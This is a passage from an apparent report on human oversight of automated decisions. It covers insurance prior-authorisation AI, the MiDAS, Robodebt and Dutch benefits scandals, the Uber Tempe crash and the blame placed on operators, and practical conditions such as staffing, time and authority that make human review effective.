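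Meanwhile, insurers are automating more of the process. *Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that Humana and the hospital system Ochsner are testing AI that largely automates prior authorisation requests. Anyone assessing such a system should ask what happens to requests it does not approve.

### What reversals on appeal can and cannot show

The 90% reversal rate that the UnitedHealth complaint treats as the tool's "error rate" covers only denials that patients appealed. If a share *a* of denied patients appeal and a share *r* of them win, the share of all denials that an appeal would overturn lies between *ar*, if nobody else would have won, and *ar* + (1 − *a*), if everyone else would have.

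| Denials | Appealed | Overturned, of those appealed | Possible range for all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 10% to 98% |
| Cigna's Medicare Advantage prior authorisation | 20% | 80% | 16% to 96% |
| Figures in the UnitedHealth complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% to almost 100% |

The first row uses rounded figures from Potter, and the second uses figures from a congressional committee chair's letter to Cigna, as ProPublica reported. The complaint took the 0.2% in the last row from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage plans.

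The share of all denials that were wrong may be well below the reversal rate on appeal, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. But the sickest patients may have strong cases and be the least able to pursue them. A reversal also does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. The treating doctor may have sent in missing records, or the insurer may have decided that a small claim was not worth contesting.

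Reversals are still informative. Medicare Advantage insurers denied about 3.2 million requests in 2023, so these rates imply that they reversed around 300,000 denials. Insurers that reverse this many denials should find out what their first reviewers missed.

To estimate the error rate of all denials, an insurer would need a random sample that includes denials nobody appealed. Independent clinicians should decide each case afresh from the full file, ideally without knowing the first result, and record whether the decisive evidence was available when the claim was first decided. With a sample of 400, the estimate would usually be within five percentage points of what those clinicians would find if they reviewed every denial. At ten minutes a file, the review would take about 67 hours, less than Cigna's doctors spent signing 300,000 denials. To measure the share of the software's wrong denials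 that doctors catch, the insurer would have to draw the sample from the software's proposed denials before the doctors sign off.

### What the rules require of the reviewer

US rules on insurance denials say more about who must decide and on what evidence than the general AI laws do.

| Rule | Who must decide | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | A physician or other health professional with relevant expertise | Medicare's coverage criteria, the patient's history, the treating doctor's recommendations and clinical notes |
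| California's SB 1120, from January 2025 | A licensed physician or other professional competent in the clinical issue | The treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances |
| Texas's SB 815, from September 2025 | Software may not make an adverse decision "wholly or partly" | The new law adds no list of evidence |
| Maryland's HB 820, from October 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care | The patient's own clinical information, not group data alone |
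| Arizona's HB 2175, from July 2026 | A medical director who reviews the denial individually | Independent medical judgement, not solely another source's recommendation |
| WISeR, from January 2026 | A licensed clinician | Medicare's existing coverage rules |

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review, but they do set deadlines, which encourage shorter reviews. Since January 2026, for example, Medicare Advantage plans have had to answer standard prior-authorisation requests within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours.

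The evidence standards can partly substitute for a time limit. A doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds cannot have considered fifty medical histories, so a regulator could use the timing as proof that the insurer broke the rule. A violation is harder to prove if the doctor spends two minutes on each file. Arizona's wording helps because it addresses deference directly, but a doctor who almost always agrees with the software can still say that each judgement was independent.

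In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare issued guidance containing the rule most relevant to nH Predict. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but it may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. It must assess the patient's actual condition. The guidance does not stop the prediction from influencing when the insurer makes that assessment.

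State laws also generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage plans or to the self-funded employer plans that cover most US workers with insurance through their jobs.

WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) brings prior authorisation to some services in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required it. The programme covers six states and is due to run through 2031. Technology companies screen requests for services such as skin substitutes and nerve-stimulator implants, but only their clinicians may decide that a request fails Medicare's rules. Medicare pays each company a share of the spending its reviews prevent.

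That payment gives the companies a reason to deny requests. To counter this, Medicare adjusts the payments for the quality of the reviews and lets providers resubmit a denied request as often as they like. Both safeguards should help, but resubmission corrects only the denials that someone has time to contest. It would be safer to pay a fixed fee for each review, whatever the outcome, and to audit a random sample of denials.

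### Benefits systems that removed the reviewer

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud without any human decision. It looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported, then sent claimants a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If a claimant didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could automatically issue a finding of fraud. The state demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times that amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

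Michigan later reviewed these cases and found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the computer made alone were wrong. Of another 22,589 findings that involved a person to some extent, 44% were wrong. The comparison suggests that people helped, though staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Still, the 44% error rate shows that involving a person does not guarantee an adequate safeguard against false accusations of fraud.

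Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, removed the officials who had checked suspected overpayments. The system took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Averaging gave them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits, so the system calculated a debt they did not owe. The claimant then had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from years before.

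Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year, but under Robodebt the government sent up to 20,000 letters a week. The government eventually accepted that debts based on averaging alone had no legal basis, and a 2021 settlement covered more than 400,000 people.

Appeals that correct individual cases do little good if nobody has to correct the rule behind them. From March 2017, while the scheme was still running, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal those rulings, which stayed unpublished, and kept using the method on everyone else.

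### Benefits systems where reviewers did not help

People were involved throughout the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013, a risk model scored applications, and an official reviewed those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International, the official got no explanation of why the model had flagged a family. The official could therefore check little except whether something in the file looked suspicious, and someone who expects fraud is likely to find something suspicious in any long file.

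The way the tax authority applied the law did further harm. A parent who had failed to document a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The algorithm was therefore only part of the problem. Officials also pursued whole groups of parents who used certain childcare agencies, and judges upheld the demands. Another reviewer would have achieved little if they had to apply the same rule with no more information than the first.

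These failures call for different remedies. Michigan could have prevented many false accusations by requiring an official to reach the claimant and hear an explanation before finding fraud. The Dutch government needed to change the repayment rule and give officials the reasons for each flag. For Robodebt, the Australian government needed a lawful method and someone to check actual fortnightly earnings, because an official who applied the averaging formula by hand would have calculated the same false debt.

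### Telling a real review from a signature

The signs of a real review are much the same for denied claims as for the bank's refused loans, and an auditor can start by checking the case file. The reviewer should have the complete records, including the treating doctor's notes or the claimant's explanation, and the system should log which documents the reviewer opened.

If the reasons in a denial letter could be sent to another patient with only the name changed, they are not specific to the case. A good reason cites a fact that, if different, would have changed the outcome, such as a therapist's note that the patient can now climb stairs unaided. The patient can then dispute that fact.

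Auditors should also read the reviewers' contracts, targets and scorecards. Reviewers' pay should not depend on denials or on agreement with a prediction. Rewarding speed can also encourage denials when an approval takes longer to justify than a refusal. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

Finally, the insurer or agency should log the time spent on each case, since an average can hide batches of instant denials among a few long reviews. The auditor should compare long review times with the documents opened and the reasons given, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else.

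## Safety drivers, and who is blamed when supervision fails

A safety driver, the employee behind the wheel of a self-driving test car, often can't take more time over a decision, as an insurance doctor who signs a denial in 1.2 seconds could have. The software rarely needs correcting, but when it makes a dangerous mistake, the driver may have two or three seconds to notice it, understand it and brake.

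People can be slow to take back control of a car even when it alerts them to do so, and a safety driver may get no alert at all. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take over after an alert when there was no emergency.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its own driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash.

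| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
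| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because the driver has taken over | Turns the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily across the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them.

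Uber designed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the driver time to take over, but the car made no sound when it began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have helped, but Uber turned it off whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

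The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked there 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and one glance earlier in the trip lasted 26.5 seconds. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

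Uber had also made her job harder. Until autumn 2017 each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver so that it could run more cars, and provided a tablet that simplified the recording.

A camera filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually did so only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors reviewing video caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's videos, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. If her earlier trips were anything like this one, a few minutes of video would have revealed the problem.

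### What happened to the driver and to Uber

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

Prosecutors pursued only the driver, Vasquez. In March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, in a letter that gave no reasons (Jones Day, 2019). Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Meyer, *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian’s Self-Driving Car Death*, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in that situation.

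In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyer blamed Uber for putting her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor told the judge that she "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road, although Uber had also given her a second job.

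### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, except that the operator's role is to protect the technology. Her argument has three premises:

1. The operator shares control with the software, and designers and managers set the conditions in which the operator works.
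2. When the system fails, the press, the public and officials hold the nearest human responsible.
3. This makes the technology look sound and draws attention away from people who may have had as much control or more.

Her first example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It began with work on a clogged filter. A valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators, who had no direct reading of the cooling water in a key tank, thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks that the filters were causing trouble.

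In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, two of whom had mostly monitored automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. It resumed whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. All 228 people on board died. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on that model.

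The first premise clearly fits Tempe, because Uber chose the braking delay, turned off the Volvo's safety system and removed the second operator. The second mostly fits too. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. The NTSB spread responsibility much more widely, but its reports don't determine legal liability.

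The third premise is weaker here. Uber escaped prosecution, but the crash damaged confidence in its technology. Arizona's governor suspended its tests, and the company kept its self-driving cars off all public roads for nine months while it changed the software and its safety procedures.

Vasquez's presence arguably protected Uber more before the crash than after it. An Arizona order issued that month required companies testing cars with nobody inside to declare that the cars met federal safety standards and could reach a safe state if the software failed. Companies with a person in the car did not have to file this declaration.

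### Negligent drivers and liable companies

One objection is that some operators deserve the blame. Vasquez broke a rule she knew about, had a clear view of the road and could have braked at any time. A useful test is how a reasonably careful person would have done in the same position. Other pilots with the same training might well have lost control of Flight 447, but a driver who obeyed the phone ban in Tempe would probably have braked in time. So "limited control" describes the pilots better than it describes Vasquez.

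Vasquez was negligent, but that does not excuse Uber. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and a company with hundreds of drivers should expect some of them to stop watching. Uber had already caught 18 using their phones, and it was wrong to rely on every driver to keep watching.

Elish also accepts that the operator does not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation-therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known anything was wrong, and investigators had traced the fault before the story became public. She expects operators to take the blame mainly right after a highly publicised accident.

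A more recent case involved Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. In April 2019 George McGee drove a Tesla through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while reaching for a dropped phone. He killed a 22-year-old woman, Naibel Benavides Leon, and severely injured her boyfriend. According to Carscoops, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025, which left the rest, about two-thirds, with McGee.

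A jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal Autopilot crash. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that $200 million of this was punitive damages and that jurors decided the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped enable driver inattention. Tesla argued that it should not be blamed for a distracted driver. In February 2026 a federal judge upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Carrier Management (2026) expected Tesla to appeal. Tesla also claims that a pretrial agreement caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, 2026). With that cap, Tesla would still owe about $170 million on Autoblog's figures.

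The verdict shows that a manufacturer can be held liable even when the driver was careless. But it came in a civil case, more than six years after the crash, from jurors who had heard evidence about the design. Criminal law has been harder on drivers. NHPR reports that prosecutors charged a California driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022, after a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light and two people died.

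### Blamed for overriding and blamed for following

The evidence that disagreeing with AI puts doctors at legal risk comes from mock trials. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues gave mock jurors cases in which a radiologist had missed something on a scan, Bettelheim reports. When an AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in a brain-bleed case and 78.7% in a lung-cancer case. Both shares were higher than when the AI had also missed the problem.

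The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable, because the flag shows that the problem was detectable and gave the radiologist a reason to look again. But a case goes to trial because a patient was harmed, so jurors see the one correct flag and none of the false ones the radiologist rightly dismissed. If only one flag in twelve is correct, as in the earlier screening example, a single flag is weak evidence of disease. Fewer jurors ruled against the doctor when the researchers told them the AI's error rate.

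Doctors can also be blamed for following wrong advice. Johns Hopkins researchers, whom Bettelheim also cites, wrote that people think the human operator controls how the technology is used, so responsibility "unduly shifts" to that person. They noted that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

An overseer can be blamed for rejecting good advice or for accepting bad advice, and gets little credit for a correct override because no harm follows. A radiologist may be safest from blame by acting on every flag and ordering another scan. Bernstein worries about such defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. It also defeats the purpose of having a radiologist review the flags.

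Bernstein's team found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce the risk of losing a malpractice case. That gives hospitals a reason to record such checks, but doctors can benefit only if their hospital gives them time to check.

### Robotaxi supervision in 2026

Robotaxi companies have been phasing out the employee who rides in the car. When Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat. In January 2026, it began offering some rides there without an employee in the car.

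Waymo's robotaxis normally carry no employee. If a car's software needs help getting past a blocked lane, for example, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who answers it or suggests a route. The software still does the driving. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Its former rival Cruise had one for every 15 to 20 cars in 2023.

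Remote assistants answer requests instead of watching an uneventful road, so they largely avoid the vigilance problem. But this works only if the car detects that it needs help. In Tempe the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which would have been too late to call a remote assistant. A car without a safety driver has to handle such emergencies itself. A remote assistant who wrongly tells a car to proceed could also get the blame, despite having a poorer view of the road than a safety driver.

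When a driver must still supervise the car, a camera can check whether they are watching the road. Since July 2026 the EU has required all new cars to have a system that warns distracted drivers. At 50 km/h or more, it must sound or show a warning after the driver has looked away for about 3.5 seconds.

Such a warning would have come about 2.5 seconds before the Tempe crash, which might have been barely enough time. A warning 23 minutes earlier, during the 26.5-second glance, would have been more useful if it had also alerted a supervisor who could stop the test. After the crash, Uber installed a system that warns the driver and sends a report to the supervisor.

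### Time budgets, shift limits and liability that follows control

A company can estimate how long a driver will have to react before it puts a car on the road. If a hazard becomes visible at distance *d*, and the car is travelling at speed *v* and can brake at rate *a*, the driver must start braking within

*d*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*)

The first term is the time until the car reaches the hazard, and the second allows for the distance it needs to stop. In Tempe the car came out of a curve 74 metres from the point of impact at 44 mph (19.7 metres per second), and could brake at about 9 metres per second squared. That gives 2.7 seconds, while the NTSB's more cautious calculation gives 1.9. At 25 mph, the top speed Uber allowed when it resumed testing, the formula gives 6 seconds. Slowing the car more than doubles the time available without requiring anything more of the driver.

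If a safety driver has less time to take over than attentive drivers need in trials, the company should slow the car, choose an easier route or make the software brake by itself. Uber eventually did all three. It restricted testing to a one-mile loop, removed the braking delay and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on.

Uber also put a second employee back in the car and cut the limit on driving time from ten hours to four per shift, with a break after two. Shorter shifts are sensible for a monotonous job, but they would not have prevented this crash, because Vasquez had been driving for only about 45 minutes. The second employee would probably have helped more, because a driver is less likely to watch television with a colleague in the car.

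Liability should also depend on what each party could control. Vasquez controlled where she looked, while Uber controlled the software, the staffing and whether anyone checked the videos. Juries can account for this by dividing responsibility by percentage, as the Florida jury did. The percentages are rough, but they give both the driver and the company a reason to be careful.

In medicine, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants laws that protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient. It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). An AMA brief assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems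 join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

The AMA has an interest in protecting its members, and broad protection from liability could give doctors less reason to check the AI's advice. But the principle is sound where the hospital chooses the tool and sets the pace. If a hospital gives a radiologist two minutes for a scan that takes five to check properly, the hospital should bear most of the liability for what the radiologist misses. If the radiologist had enough time and did not look at the scan, the radiologist should bear most of it.

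## Giving overseers the competence, time and authority they need

A radiologist who has to rush a scan is more likely to miss a tumour and less to blame for missing it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that the conditions that make it fair to hold overseers responsible are nearly the same as those that let them prevent harm.

### Four conditions, and what an organisation adds to them

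Sterz and colleagues list four conditions, and an effective overseer must meet all of them:

- causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects, which a broken stop button does not allow;
- epistemic access: the overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and to see what would reduce it;
- self-control: the overseer can choose an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job can prevent;
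- fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

A person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, and one who also has fitting intentions is an effective overseer. Competence is not a separate condition because it mostly consists of knowing what to do and being able to do it.

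According to former employees, Cigna's doctors could change a denial but had not seen the patient's records, so they had causal power without epistemic access. The experiment *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that overseers notice when they lack such power or access. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash.

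The four conditions work better as a checklist than as a test. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because that depends on the setting. A bank therefore can't tell from the definition whether twelve minutes and a payslip are enough and has to try them out.

Gaube and colleagues extend these conditions to a whole organisation in a framework that came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They divide oversight among people who correct single outputs, people who look for patterns and redesign the system, and people who enforce laws and contracts. At the bank, these could be the clerk, an analyst who compares refusal rates between groups each month, and a compliance officer who can demand that the provider retrain the model.

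They also split the overseer's knowledge into parts so that a manager can fix each gap separately. Suppose a clerk confirms a refusal even though the applicant's payslip contradicts the software's income figure. If the payslip was not in the file, the bank must collect it. If it was on the fourth tab, the bank should move it to where the clerk will see it. If the clerk saw the mismatch and thought it was harmless, the clerk needs training.

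Sterz and colleagues are clearer about motives than Gaube and colleagues, who mention willingness as one part of an overseer's capability, alongside skill and authority. Sterz and colleagues make it a separate condition, which helps a manager spot a clerk who could catch errors but benefits from letting them through.

Two data protection authorities offer more practical advice. The Dutch authority's guidance, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), appeared as a consultation draft in March 2025 and in final form in July. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the guidance calls for manageable workloads, genuine authority to override and monitoring of override rates. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), on human oversight, adopts the four conditions and lists measures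 to support them. The next table shows roughly how the conditions match the Dutch headings and what a manager has to decide.

| Condition | Heading in the Dutch guidance | Decisions for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Process | Who can reverse a refusal, and whether anyone else must approve |
| Epistemic access | People; technology and design | Whom to hire, what to teach them, what the screen shows |
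| Self-control | Technology and design; process | Minutes per file, length of shifts, variety in the work |
| Fitting intentions | People; governance | Targets, pay and reporting lines |

### Competence

A loan reviewer should be able to decide an application without the software. The Dutch draft asks organisations to check whether reviewers can do this, whether they understand basic statistics, and whether they know which data the algorithm uses and how often it is wrong. A reviewer who understands loans but not the software would have to redo the whole assessment to check the software's result. Where one person can't master both subjects, as in some medical work, the draft suggests a team that includes someone who can evaluate the algorithm.

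Reviewers especially need to know the system's typical errors. In the Dutch authority's examples, an algorithm mistakes a misplaced comma for a suspiciously large sum, or misinterprets an empty address field when the person's address is protected. A bank could keep its own list of errors, such as debts counted twice or parental leave treated as a lost job, and revise it whenever the provider updates the software.

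The EDPS recommends showing trainees cases in which the system failed, citing evidence that this can reduce automation bias. In a small laboratory experiment published in 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. People who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly, but the training did not fully stop them from following wrong advice. Sterz and colleagues note that the benefits of training seem inconsistent across studies.

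Training should therefore end with a test on unfamiliar files, not just a certificate of attendance. The files should include plenty of correct refusals, because trainees who see only the software's errors may learn to override it too often. The Dutch draft warns trainers not to present the algorithm as infallible or better than people. But if the software is more accurate than the reviewers, hiding that would also encourage mistaken overrides. Trainers would do better to tell reviewers the software's measured error rate for each kind of case.

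Reviewers also need practice without the software, or they may lose skills, as the Polish colonoscopy doctors may have done. The Dutch draft suggests regularly giving them decisions to make unaided. If one file in 20 came without a score, a reviewer who handles 30 files a day would judge seven or eight without one each week. The draft also suggests adding to the review queue randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not flag. A clerk who sees only proposed refusals can get used to refusing, and including some proposed approvals means the clerk has to look at each file.

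### Time

Suppose a bank's software proposes 1,000 refusals a day, and a proper review takes 12 minutes on average. Reviewing them all properly would take 200 hours a day. If each reviewer can spend six hours a day on files, with the rest going to breaks, meetings and training, the bank needs 34 reviewers on duty. Ten reviewers would have 60 hours between them, or 3.6 minutes for each file.

In general, *n* cases a day at *m* minutes each, with *h* hours of review time per person, require

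*nm*/(60*h*)

reviewers, rounded up. This is a minimum. At 34 reviewers the bank has almost no slack, so a day with 1,100 cases would require 37. If 15% of staff are usually on holiday, ill or in training, it must employ 40 people to have 34 at work.

The hardest number to find is *m*. The bank can't get it by timing current reviewers, because they may already be rushing. The Dutch draft sets no standard time, but recommends running through the process several times with reviewers before the system goes live, with artificial data if necessary, to test how long they need. The bank could give reviewers files with known answers, randomly vary the time allowed, and record the catch rate and false-override rate at each setting. Here are invented results for software that gets 50 of the 1,000 refusals wrong.

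| Minutes per file | Reviewers on duty | Catch rate | False-override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 10 | 20% | 3% | 68.5 |
| 8 | 23 | 45% | 2% | 46.5 |
| 12 | 34 | 60% | 1% | 29.5 |
| 20 | 56 | 64% | 1% | 27.5 |

In this example, the ten hurried reviewers do more harm than good. Lengthening reviews from 12 to 20 minutes requires another 22 reviewers and removes only two more errors a day, so 12 minutes looks about right. At that length, each error avoided takes the bank nearly ten hours of work. That is probably worthwhile for a wrongly refused mortgage, but perhaps not for a small credit limit increase.

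Average review time helps in deciding how many staff to hire, but it should not become a limit on each file. If 80% of files take 6 minutes and the other 20% take 36, the average is 12 minutes. A clerk limited to 12 minutes per file would have twice the time needed for the easy files but only a third of the time needed for the hard ones.

If a bank has 1,000 automated refusals to review but can afford only ten reviewers, who have time to review 300 properly, it should give them only 300. It then has to find another safeguard for the other 700 applicants or stop refusing them automatically. If the ten reviewers have to cover all 1,000 files, all the refusals may count as solely automated.

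Having enough time won't help a reviewer who can't concentrate. The EDPS starts its list of measures with stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours, and describes content moderators who must judge distressing posts within seconds, often without counselling. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and theories of job design, links self-control to stimulating work and autonomy. A bank could let reviewers alternate between checking refusals, handling appeals and investigating recurring errors.

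### Authority without penalties

A clerk may be allowed to reverse a refusal but not know how. In one Dutch example, a monitoring system warns a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but has never learned how to change it.

Fear can be a bigger obstacle. Clerks at Poland's job centres rarely overrode the program. Their handbook said the system recorded every change, and a trainer told staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

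The Dutch authority wants reviewers to be able to override the algorithm without being punished for mistakes, but it also wants organisations to assess the quality of their work. The bank can do both if it examines confirmations and overrides equally, and responds to honest mistakes with feedback or training. It can still discipline a clerk who never opens the files. The draft warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm, so the bank should tell them in advance what it records and why.

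Ordinary productivity targets can penalize clerks for overriding decisions. Suppose confirming a refusal takes eight minutes, while overriding one takes 25 because the clerk has to phone an employer and write to the applicant. A clerk with a target of 40 files in a six-hour day can override at most two refusals and still meet it, even if more should be overridden. The bank could drop the target, or count an override as three files.

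Reviewers also need somewhere to take their doubts. The Dutch draft says that training should tell them where to go with concerns, questions or feedback. A clerk who is unsure about one applicant needs a more experienced colleague to ask, but one who has seen the same wrong income figure in twelve files needs someone with the power to correct or suspend the software. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group lacked the power to change how the algorithm was applied.

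### Independence

The people who check decisions should not work for the unit that gains from them. The Dutch draft describes a firm that handles claims for insurers and tells its reviewers not to favour policyholders too often. Such reviewers might fail to protect anyone, even with all the skills and powers they need.

Loan reviewers have a reason to grant bad loans if they report to the head of sales, and a reason to confirm wrong refusals if they report to the manager responsible for losses on bad loans. A compliance or complaints department would be more neutral, provided that its budget doesn't depend on whether loans are granted or refused. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where a manager whose job is to invite the best candidates must also correct unfair rankings, perhaps by inviting candidates who look weaker on paper.

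The EDPS also sets out proposals by the legal scholar Johann Laux, who wants institutions to assume that overseers may be biased or self-interested. His proposals include rotating people out of oversight roles and having several people decide together. Rotation reduces the risk that reviewers grow too close to the managers they check, but it also removes experienced reviewers. It is probably better suited to auditors than to clerks, who need time to learn the software's errors. The EDPS acknowledges that neither measure will help much if the whole organisation shares the bias.

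### Colleagues, developers and applicants

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight is better understood through relationships among people than through the link between one person and a machine. Professionals develop their judgement partly by consulting each other, and an AI system that seems certain may discourage them from doing so. They also need contact with developers, who may not know how people do the work.

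This is an argument rather than a test of oversight, but it fits the Colorado child-welfare trial, in which teams discussed each case and made better choices when they had a score. The trial didn't compare teams with individuals, so it can't show how much the discussion contributed. Relationships can also make oversight worse, as happened with the Polish managers. Nor can good relationships replace missing information, such as a payslip, so the bank should treat these contacts as an addition to good information and formal authority.

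At the bank with 34 reviewers, a weekly one-hour meeting on difficult files would take 34 hours of reviewers' time, enough to review 170 of the week's 5,000 files. That seems a reasonable use of time if a developer attends and the clerks' reports lead to corrections. Contact with applicants can be just as useful, because an applicant can explain a gap that no one else understands. But according to the Dutch draft, people may find requests for more information burdensome, so training should cover when a call is justified.

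### What the screen shows, and in what order

People tend to stick with their first impression, so a clerk who first reads "high risk" in red may interpret everything else accordingly. The Dutch draft recommends more neutral displays and warns that even alphabetical order could lead staff to investigate people from Amsterdam more often than people from Zoetermeer.

A screen for loan refusals could present information in this order:

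1. The application, the supporting documents and the applicant's comments, with a way to request or correct data.
2. A box in which the clerk records a provisional decision and the main reason for it.
3. The software's recommendation and its main reasons, each beside the document that supports or contradicts it.
4. The score in context, such as "12 in 100 applicants with this score default", and any known weakness of the software in such cases.
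5. Equally prominent buttons to confirm or reverse the refusal, with a short reason required for either.

Specific reasons such as "unstable income" or "existing debts" give the clerk something to check, unlike a bare score of 0.5. But a simple explanation can make bad advice more convincing. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The source document therefore matters more than the explanation, because the clerk can use it to check whether the stated reason is true.

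Recording a provisional decision won't be enough by itself, because people in earlier experiments gave up correct first answers after seeing wrong advice. The bank could send a file to a second reviewer whenever a clerk switches to the software's view without citing a new fact. Nobody appears to have tested this exact rule, but it would take less time than having two people read every file. The bank should use the same screen in its timing trial, since reading the documents first takes longer than glancing at a score.

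### An overseer's post in a lending department

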